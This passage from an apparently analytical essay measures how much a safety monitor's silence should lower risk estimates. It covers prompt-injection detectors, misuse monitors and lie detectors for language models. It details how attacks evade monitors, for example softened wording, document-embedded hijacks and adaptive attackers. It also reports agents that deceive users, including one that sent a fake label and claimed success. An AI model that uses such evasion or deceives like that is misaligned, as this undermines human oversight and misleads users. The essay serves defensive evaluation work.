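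Unfamiliar harmless text can also trigger false alarms. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but 31% of those taken from public collections on security-related topics. If its miss rate were the same on both, its negative likelihood ratio would be about 1.4 times as high on the security prompts.

### Thresholds set before the attacks change

An operator has to choose a threshold before new attacks arrive. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, reproduced this situation with three released detectors: ProtectAI v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, one about four times the size of the other. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts typed directly to a model, then kept it fixed for five kinds of input:

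- injections typed directly
- emails and tables carrying scams or misinformation
- the same documents carrying instructions that hijack the model's answer, such as an order to reply in another language
- jailbreaks
- harmless prompts containing words that are common in injections

Each cell below gives the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the negative likelihood ratio that follows from them.

| Attack | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
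|---|---|---|---|
| Typed directly | 55%, 1%, 0.55 | 53%, 1%, 0.54 | 84%, 1%, 0.85 |
| Scam or misinformation in a document | 65%, 40%, 1.08 | 22%, 15%, 0.25 | 90%, 3%, 0.92 |
| Hijack in a document | 69%, 40%, 1.15 | 69%, 15%, 0.81 | 97%, 3%, 0.99 |
| Jailbreak | 14%, 1%, 0.14 | 1%, 17%, 0.01 | 8%, 20%, 0.10 |

Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Silence was strong evidence against a jailbreak, which resembles the attacks these detectors were built to catch, but weak or worthless evidence against a hijack. ProtectAI v2's silence on a document was, if anything, slight evidence that the document contained an injection. Even on the direct prompts, where there was no distribution shift, the detectors missed more than half of the attacks. They also raised false alarms on 13% to 46% of the harmless prompts with suspicious words.

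Choosing a new threshold didn't make the detectors reliable on documents. When Biswas set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, ProtectAI v2 missed at least 98% of both kinds of document attack, and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 68% of the scams and misinformation and 96% of the hijacks. Their scores for attacks and harmless documents overlapped too much for any threshold to separate the two well.

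A language model that Biswas prompted to judge whether a text contained an injection had a problem that was easier to fix. At its original threshold, it missed 80.5% of the hijacks and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Its AUROC on the hijacks was still 0.909, so a lower threshold could have caught many more of them. Operators can often find and correct such a threshold using only harmless documents, because a false-alarm rate far below the intended one suggests that the threshold is too high.

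The detectors missed some attacks that work. Biswas gave the injected documents to two small language models with no other defence, and about two in five injections succeeded. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2, missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones, so silence from these detectors didn't make an injection that was present any less likely to succeed.

A further experiment suggests why the monitors missed hijacks. Prompt-Guard-2 responded mainly to harmful wording, which most hijacks lack. ProtectAI v2 gave innocuously worded instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone, but 0.07 when Biswas placed them in a document. These results come from one collection of short documents, and the injection was always at the end.

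### Near-certain scores on missed attacks

Each detector outputs a score between zero and one, which developers may read as the probability of an attack. Biswas found that the attacks the detectors missed had average scores between 0.00 and 0.01 in every case with enough misses to measure. A developer who read these scores as probabilities would conclude that the missed attacks were almost certainly safe.

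The low thresholds explain much of the high average confidence that missed attacks were benign. They lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so a missed attack had to score below 0.028, and the average confidence had to exceed 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks' average scores, roughly 0.001 to 0.007, were well below the thresholds. A raw score of 0.002 therefore does not mean a 0.2% chance of attack. A rule that sends scores near 0.5 to a human reviewer would have caught none of these attacks.

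A common check on whether scores can serve as probabilities is the expected calibration error. It sorts inputs into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with the share of its inputs that are attacks, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more inputs:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{average score}_b - \text{attack share}_b\right|$$

For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on scams and misinformation, this error was only 0.062 over all the documents but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

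The pooled figure was low because attacks were rare. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. If a detector scored every document zero, all 838 would fall in one bin with an attack share of 7.2%, so the pooled error would be only 0.072 even though the detector caught no attacks. If one document in 1,000 were an attack, the pooled error would be 0.001. Biswas proves that $m$ missed attacks with scores near zero, among $N$ inputs, can add at most $m/N$ to the pooled error. On attacks alone, the correct score is always one, so the same detector would have an error of one.

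The attack-only error also cannot replace the miss rate. A detector that scored every document 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated for this test, yet its attack-only error would be 0.93. That error is high whenever attacks get low scores, even if harmless documents score lower. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the same 60 attacks because its threshold was only 0.004, and its negative likelihood ratio was 0.25.

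### Detectors that transferred

Some detectors handle unfamiliar attacks well. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses the model's attention (how strongly it links different parts of its input) to compare incoming text with the assigned task. The researchers trained it on agents from four fields, such as coding and shopping, and tested it on four others, where it missed at most about 4% of attacks. This was a mild test because the same language model wrote the attacks for all eight fields. On IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers, the better version of the detector still missed almost no injections in tool outputs and between 4% and 10% of direct injections. The method may transfer because it compares the text with the task, and an innocuously worded instruction can still conflict with the task.

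*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results for the narrower problem of detecting attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions from a model. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, and their detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which probably makes an unseen family easier to recognize.

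The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) looks for injections that take effect only when a certain condition is met. It caught 88.0% of attacks assembled from unseen parts, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, which gives a negative likelihood ratio of 0.13. When the researchers tested the attack text without a surrounding document, the AUROC was 0.9999. They caution against relying on that figure because a shortcut could have produced it.

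A detector that does well on one unfamiliar set of prompts may do poorly on the next. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on one pool of prompts and tested them on three unfamiliar sets. With false alarms limited to 1%, one of their strongest detectors caught 74% of attacks in the familiar test and 34% in the first unfamiliar set. The best detector overall changed from set to set. ProtectAI v2 caught no attacks at that limit in a set whose harmless prompts resembled injections, but outperformed the detectors they compared it with on a more conventional set.

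Auto mode's classifier also improved on unseen attacks in the exercise discussed above, which Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes as a pilot for its methods of attacking monitors. Anthropic reported that misses fell from 12% to 7%, but this is only partly evidence of transfer because it covers both the attacks Apollo had shared and those it had held back. Both sets came from one team in one short pilot, so the held-back attacks may have been new examples of familiar kinds. The earlier stress test, in which the classifier missed 70% of the harmful actions it examined, involved a much larger change.

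### Choosing a miss rate for the update

An operator usually expects both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. If a share $u$ of attacks is unfamiliar, and the monitor misses $m_f$ of the familiar ones and $m_n$ of the new ones, the miss rate to use in the update is

$$m = (1-u)\,m_f + u\,m_n$$

The next table shows the risk after the monitor stays silent, using illustrative values of 1 in 1,000 for the prior, 1% for the false-alarm rate and 5% for the miss rate on familiar attacks. The miss rates on unfamiliar attacks are close to those measured for Fomin's probe on Mosscap, Akhi's classifier on the withheld kinds, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 on hijacks.

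| Share of attacks that are unfamiliar | Misses 20% of them | Misses 55% | Misses 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 19,800 |
| 10% | 1 in 15,200 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 11,300 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,020 |

A small share of unfamiliar attacks can account for most of the monitor's misses. If 10% of attacks are unfamiliar and the monitor misses 97% of those and 5% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 14.2%, and about two thirds of the missed attacks are unfamiliar. Making the monitor perfect on familiar attacks would lower the miss rate only to 9.7%. If the monitor missed every unfamiliar attack, the formula would be the same as the one for coverage.

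The miss rate on familiar attacks should come from fresh examples of known kinds. The miss rate on unfamiliar attacks should be a weighted average over several held-out tests that favors those closest to the operator's own use. The share $u$ is the hardest to estimate. An operator can count what fraction of the attacks discovered in recent months were of kinds absent from the monitor's training data. If the operator has a random sample of past attacks, the missing mass gives another estimate.

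A count of past attacks will usually be too low if the monitor found most of the attacks in it. Suppose 10% of attacks are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 45% of those and 95% of the rest. Only 5% of its detections will be unfamiliar attacks, half their true share. Incident reports and random audits of silent actions can help correct the count.

An operator who knows that an input is unfamiliar to the monitor should use the last row of the table instead of an average. For example, if a web page contains encoded text and the monitor's developers never trained or tested it on such text, the average for all web pages understates the risk. The operator should also check the false-alarm rate on such inputs. If that rate were 40% instead of 1%, as ProtectAI v2's was on documents, the odds of harm after silence would be about 1.6 times as high.

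### Attackers who adapt

The mixture works for accidental shift, such as a new document format or an attacker who doesn't know which monitor is in use. An attacker who can test variations against the monitor will choose one that gets through. The share of unfamiliar attacks in past traffic then no longer matters. If $m_i$ is the miss rate on the attacker's option $i$, the relevant figure is

$$m = \max_i m_i$$

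or one minus the lowest detection rate among the options. DistilBERT's average detection rate across Shire and Kim's four fields was 86%, but its lowest was 43.5%. Someone who knew of the weakness and could phrase an attack in the vocabulary of computer code would get past it 57% of the time, compared with 14% for someone who picked a field at random. If a quarter of attacks came from people who knew, the overall miss rate would be about 25%.

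Adaptive attacks have beaten many published defences, including twelve in a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that Fomin cites. Held-out tests don't measure this risk, because their attacks don't adapt to the monitor. The 720 failed injection attempts against Claude Code don't measure it either. According to Anthropic, they were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. Those attacks didn't transfer to the newer models with auto mode on, but an attacker who could practise on that set-up might do better.

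An operator comparing detection rates should include only attacks that still make the agent do what the attacker wants. When Jia and colleagues optimized attacks to evade their detector, its miss rate rose slightly, but the attacks became much less likely to work on the model. The operator should therefore test evasion and success together, because the attack detected least often may have no effect on the agent.

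The lowest measured rate is also uncertain. When a test covers many kinds of attack, the lowest detection rate is partly due to chance, so it needs a second test on fresh examples. DistilBERT's detection rate on the code attacks had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across five training runs. Even if the second test confirms the rate, it covers only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to try, and an attacker may find one that the monitor catches less often.

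## Misuse monitors and the requests a model would answer

A user who wants harmful help from a language model has to get past the model as well as the monitor. If the model refuses, it makes no difference whether the monitor noticed the request. Harm requires two events: the model complies and the monitor stays silent. For a harmful request, the chance of both is

$$P(\text{complies and silent}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{silent} \mid \text{complies})$$

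The last term is the miss rate among requests the model would answer. Developers usually test monitors on a benchmark of harmful requests, including many that the model would refuse. That test gives $P(\text{silent})$, the miss rate on all harmful requests, which invites a naive product:

$$P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{silent})$$

The two products are equal only if the monitor misses answered requests as often as refused ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors usually miss answered requests more often.

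### The same requests in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write three versions of each. The indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening it. All three ask for the same thing. Two people checked this on a sample of 100 sets, and one found it true of 97% of them and the other of 100%.

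Karne then gave each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one response provided the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests when the wording was indirect, 71 when it was direct and 12 when it was blunt. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. The graders compared the answers with the original request, so Gemma was not just giving harmless answers to milder questions.

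Karne tested seven monitors, all of which read only the request. Four are text guards, which are language models trained or instructed to classify text as safe or unsafe. The other three use Gemma's activations. Two of these are probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares the activations with averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users.

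The table gives the results for the indirect versions. The products are shares of all 647 requests, and the last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened.

| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Naive product | Correct product | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 45% | 50% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 32% | 39% | 245 |
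| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 24% | 28% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 22% | 24% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 30% | 42% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 29% | 41% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 29% | 40% | 261 |

For example, Gemma answered 52.6% of the indirect requests, and Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of those it answered. The share of requests that were answered and not flagged was therefore 0.526 × 0.74, or 39%. Using Qwen3Guard's 40% flag rate for all the indirect requests would underestimate that share as 0.526 × 0.60, or 32%.

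These products apply to a user who can try about eight times, because one harmful response in eight was enough to count. Both would be lower for a single attempt.

### Where the naive product fails worst

The naive product is not far off for indirect requests, because Gemma answered more than half of them and they dominate the overall miss rate. It fails badly when the model refuses nearly everything. Here are Qwen3Guard's results for all three wordings:

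| Wording | Answered by Gemma | Missed, all requests | Missed, answered requests | Naive product | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.6% | 60% | 74% | 32% | 39% |
| Direct | 11.0% | 11% | 31% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Blunt | 1.9% | 1% | 25% | 0.02% | 0.5% |

The naive product is too low by a factor of nearly three for direct requests and roughly 20 for blunt ones. Benchmarks consist mostly of direct and blunt requests. Only 14 of the 647 requests were indirect in their original wording. Gemma answered 60 of the 647.

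An operator who has only a benchmark's overall miss rate can still put an upper limit on the figure that matters. The requests that the monitor misses and the model answers can't outnumber all the requests the monitor misses, so

$$P(\text{silent} \mid \text{complies}) \le \frac{P(\text{silent})}{P(\text{complies})}$$

This limit is often useless. Qwen3Guard missed 11% of the direct requests and Gemma answered 11%, so the monitor could in principle have missed every request that Gemma answered. A monitor with a low miss rate on a benchmark may therefore add no protection.

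A monitor's silence updates the risk that the model gave a harmful answer, so both the prior risk and the miss rate must refer to requests the model answered. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and all the harmful ones are indirect. With Gemma's compliance rate, the prior risk of a harmful answer is about 1 in 1,900. Silence from gpt-oss-safeguard lowers it to about 1 in 4,200, but silence from Llama Guard 3 lowers it only to about 1 in 2,000, although Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions of the requests.

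### Why the model and the monitors miss the same requests

Karne's explanation is that both the model and the monitors treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. When a user softens a request, Gemma becomes more likely to answer it and the monitors become less likely to flag it.

To test this, Karne measured how far Gemma's activations lay along a "harm direction", the difference between its average activations on known harmful and harmless prompts. One unit is the standard deviation among ordinary harmless prompts. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 units, and those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when softened, softening lowered the score by 3.8 units. Latent Guard raises an alarm at 2.1, between the averages for refused and answered requests, so it tends to flag requests that Gemma would refuse anyway.

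A second experiment changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. Karne calculated the average shift in activations from indirect to blunt wording and added it while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, which suggests that the guard was responding to bluntness itself. Karne treats this one experiment on one guard as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

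Severity is another possible explanation. The answered and refused requests in each wording are different requests, so Gemma may answer the milder ones while the monitors flag the more serious ones. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text guards combined detected refused requests at 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate for answered ones. Severity could still vary within a category, but it can't explain why the same request is easier to flag when it is worded more bluntly.

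Lowering the thresholds helped some monitors much more than others. With false alarms at 10% instead of 1%, WildGuard passed 39 of the 344 softened requests, while Llama Guard 3 passed 272. Pairing monitors caught few of the missed requests at the same false-alarm rate. The results also depended on which harmless prompts were used to set the thresholds. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of a different collection of users' prompts, every monitor missed more requests, passing between 258 and 330.

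The gap also depends on the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests, and Qwen3Guard flagged about 36% of those, compared with 26% of the ones Gemma answered. The guard's verdict on each request was the same in both cases, but the two models answered different sets of requests. A model that refuses more can therefore raise a monitor's miss rate on answered requests while giving fewer harmful answers overall, as Gemma did here.

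### Retraining a guard

Since the problem seems to come from wording, Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The table shows how each set of training data affected detection and false alarms, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. "Alarming words" means harmless requests that contain a violent-sounding word, such as a programmer's question about killing a process.

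| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

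Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests almost eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings reduced those false alarms to 1.1% and left detection at 89%.

The guard still wrongly flags 9.4% of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Karne cut this to 4.8% by also training on such requests and penalizing changes to the guard's original scores on harmless text. Detection stayed at 88%, but the guard caught fewer attacks that use persuasion.

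Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding to the guard's training data 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from a benchmark of excessive refusals. Many attacks use the same indirect style, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe. Its average detection rate on 24 other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, which was its rate before any retraining.

The balanced training lowered the negative likelihood ratio for answered indirect requests from 0.77 to 0.11. The extra false alarms on requests with alarming words burden users, but would raise the ratio only to 0.12 if the miss rate were the same.

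The 89% is probably too high for other kinds of rewording, because the same procedure produced the training and test versions. Average detection on the 24 unfamiliar benchmarks rose only from 44% to 55%. Karne also tested only single requests in English, not long conversations or agents carrying out tasks.

### What developers report about production monitors

Most published detection rates for misuse monitors don't separate requests the model would answer from those it would refuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the monitors Google deployed. They count misses over all attack prompts, whether or not Gemini would have answered them. Like Karne's monitors, these probes read only the request. The jailbreak detection rates discussed earlier have the same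 limitation. Tehabsim and colleagues explain that these rates count attack prompts detected, not harmful outputs prevented.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reports that, without other safeguards, the model gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of challenging prompts from testers with biology PhDs. In a separate test, a monitor that classifies biology conversations missed 16.2% of harmful cases. Multiplying the two rates as if the two failures were independent, which OpenAI does not do, suggests that about 1.3% of such prompts would get an unsafe response that the monitor misses. The true figure could be higher if the monitor does worse on the prompts where the model fails, or lower because the monitor's test deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

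The same system card also reports a monitoring result for cases where the model complied. Testers on the red-teaming platform Gray Swan submitted 277 jailbreaks, which OpenAI sorted into six groups. OpenAI reviewed ten from each group and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading errors, so the monitor missed none of the 58 real cases. If these cases are independent, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about 5%. If the monitor would block either all or none of the jailbreaks in a group, there are only six independent cases and the limit is 39%.

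This is still much better than any of Karne's monitors did on answered indirect requests. One likely reason is that OpenAI's monitor reads the model's answer, which may be explicit even when the request is not. It also covers a single subject. However, the UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, and OpenAI was patching it at the time.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) describes another test limited to cases where the model complied. Expert testers got the model to fail, and the safety classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks they found. The card doesn't give the number of cases, so we can't calculate a miss rate from the result. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The increase could come from better detection, more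 attempts or a stricter policy.

Other figures measure the model and monitor together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. To count, an attack had to get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack could succeed only if the model answered and the monitor missed it, so this is strong evidence about the whole system. The monitor's miss rate can't be calculated from this result, because it counts attacks that work on several questions rather than single harmful answers, and there is no count of how often the model alone would have complied.

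OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model and its monitors together, run by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. With safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The other 17.1% got past both the model and the monitors, though the resulting answers can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is aimed at the problem Karne found, and it should help if safeguards fail on the same requests because they share training data. But separate training may not be enough, since the four text guards Karne tested did worse on the requests that Google's model answered, even though developers other than Google built them.

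### Measuring the miss rate on answered requests

An operator can measure the conditional miss rate directly by running the model on harmful requests with the monitor's blocking turned off, sampling several responses to each, and keeping the requests that produce a harmful answer. The miss rate is the share of these requests that the monitor does not flag. If the monitor also reads answers, it should see the ones the model gave. Karne's version of this test required 5,176 responses for each wording and a language model to judge them.

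When a model refuses most misuse requests, few answered requests remain for measuring the monitor's miss rate. Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests, and Qwen3Guard missed three of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 57% for the miss rate. Softer wording or known jailbreaks will produce more answered requests, but the measured miss rate then applies to users who phrase their requests in those ways.

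The operator also has to remeasure the monitor's miss rate when the model changes. On one set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological harm, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. The prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so the contrast exaggerates the difference in ordinary use. Even so, the miss rate on the roughly 90% of prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse could be very different from the rate on the roughly 2% that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse.

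## Deception monitors and a model that may know it is watched

A deception monitor watches a model that may know about the monitor. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define "strategic deception" as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Testers need many confirmed cases of strategic deception to measure a monitor's miss rate, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have them.

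*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points to recent real incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. We know about these incidents because somebody noticed them, so they overrepresent deception that is easy to catch. Most published detection rates therefore come from models that researchers instructed or trained to deceive.

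### What an instructed lie can stand in for

One test in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the US President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher". A detector that flags the reply to the President may have learned to recognize acting rather than deception.

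Training a model to deceive has a similar problem. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, as an opossum plays dead. Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it insisted on this so firmly that they think its belief about itself had changed. A lie detector may be right to stay silent on a reflex or a sincere mistake, so detection rates from these tests can be too low as well as too high.

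A detection rate measured on instructed lies applies to unprompted deception only if both leave the same trace in whatever the monitor reads. Researchers have to test this for each monitor, and results so far range from nearly full transfer to none.

### A linear probe for lies

A linear probe takes the activations that one layer of a language model produces for each token (a word or part of a word). It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If $h_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$ and $w$ the list of weights, the score for a reply of $n$ tokens is

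$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

To find the weights, researchers run the model on the same statements twice, once under a prompt to be honest and once under a prompt to deceive. They then fit a logistic regression that separates the two sets of activations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes such a probe on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. Its threshold is set using 1,000 ordinary replies, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about ten of them score above it.

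That probe reproduces one from 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that it detected 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe and found a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, detection fell to 73.2%, which raises the negative likelihood ratio from 0.04 to 0.27. If the prior risk is 1 in 1,000, a silent monitor would lower it to 1 in 3,700 instead of 1 in 24,700.

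### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. Some act on a belief that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, and others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. Each model states the hidden belief in its written reasoning and denies it in its answer.

The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that pass. If $B$ is the balanced accuracy and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

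$$\text{negative likelihood ratio} = 1 - \frac{2B-1}{1-f} \le 2(1-B)$$

The table uses this upper limit. The balanced accuracies are medians, except for the language model's 0.82, which is its overall result on the trained models.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Ratio at most | Trained lies | Ratio at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, as above | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
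| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

The linear probe's silence is fairly good evidence against a prompted lie but almost no evidence against a trained one. Training isn't the only reason for this weakness, because the probe was also at chance when Cooney and colleagues only prompted a model to hide the user's gender. It apparently can't detect this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training did cause its lower score on the trained version.

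Results on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of different kinds of lies, are similarly uneven. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a linear probe on other data and tested it on four of the benchmark's sets. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained instead on half of each set, using the model's activations on a follow-up question.

| Kind of lie | AUROC | Lies flagged | AUROC, trained on the set |
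|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| A deliberately wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows a dangerous subject | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that lies usually scored lower than honest replies, so a low score on that set is a reason for suspicion. The high figures in the last column show that the activations contained usable evidence that the original probe's weights missed. Doubtful labels may explain part of the poor result on dangerous questions. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check that set's labels for Llama 3.3 70B, and the checker's answers contradicted 34% of the labels marking a reply as a lie.

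Larger probes with more training data do much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts, most of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Some probes read many tokens and six layers at once. To monitor an agent, the researchers add a similar question after each step and compare the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents are told to carry out a hidden side task. On one large model, with false alarms at 1%, a probe flagged a larger share of the steps after the side task began than a language model that read only the agent's actions. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points.

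The same approach worked on most of the eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. But a much simpler test, measuring how readily the model itself would admit to an untruthful answer, did about as well. Smith and colleagues expect a more capable deceiver not to reveal its deception when asked, so these models are probably easier to catch than the ones that matter most.

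A lie detector also leaves some deception untested. Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for statements that the model believes are false, so a misleading but true statement can pass.

### Deception that nobody requested

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 477 everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, without telling them to lie. Each task put the agent under pressure, for example through a broken file, a search limit or a notice from a supposed authority. One agent had to forward a return label but found the attachment unreadable. It created a text file with the same name, sent that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

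A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had done. Among the runs the language model could judge, the share with a deceptive report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test doesn't establish intent, so some of these reports may be careless rather than strategic.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to detect false claims. Its AUROC was 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. They set the false alarm rate per turn but measured detection per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. At a false alarm rate of 1% per turn, the probe flags 1% of honest runs if false alarms always fall in the same few runs, and about 15% if they are independent across turns. The table gives the negative likelihood ratio for a run under each assumption.

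| False alarms per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Ratio, alarms clustered | Ratio, alarms independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The perfect result in the last row comes from only 37 deceptive runs and could involve flagging more than half of the honest runs. The probe read the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agent's transcript. The probe can therefore detect signs of deception in the text but not a secret present only in the agent's activations.

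Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their four probes on another kind of uninstructed lie, the false statements that models developed in China make about politically sensitive subjects. All four had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. This is good evidence that a probe trained on artificial lies can catch lies that a developer's training produced. The test was easier than real use, though, because it kept only fully truthful and maximally deceptive answers.

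### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a second language model can read it for signs of a hidden aim. This method was the best detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests, but they had removed every lie whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. The 0.82 therefore excludes the lies that such a monitor would find hardest to catch. This is another form of verification bias, and it makes the monitor's silence look more informative than it is.

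The same detector has little evidence to use when a model writes no reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B and several older Gemma models. By the upper limit above, its silence in such cases could leave the odds of a lie almost unchanged.

OpenAI has released a set of evaluations for measuring how well a monitor can work from a model's reasoning. They fall into three groups:

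- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer.
- Process tests ask how the model reached its answer.
- Outcome tests ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model did something it shouldn't have.

OpenAI's summary score, g-mean², is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that pass. It is high only when both are high, but it doesn't determine how much a monitor's silence should lower the estimated risk. A score of 0.8 could come from 80% detection with no false alarms, which gives a negative likelihood ratio of 0.2, or from 100% detection with 20% false alarms, which gives a ratio of zero.

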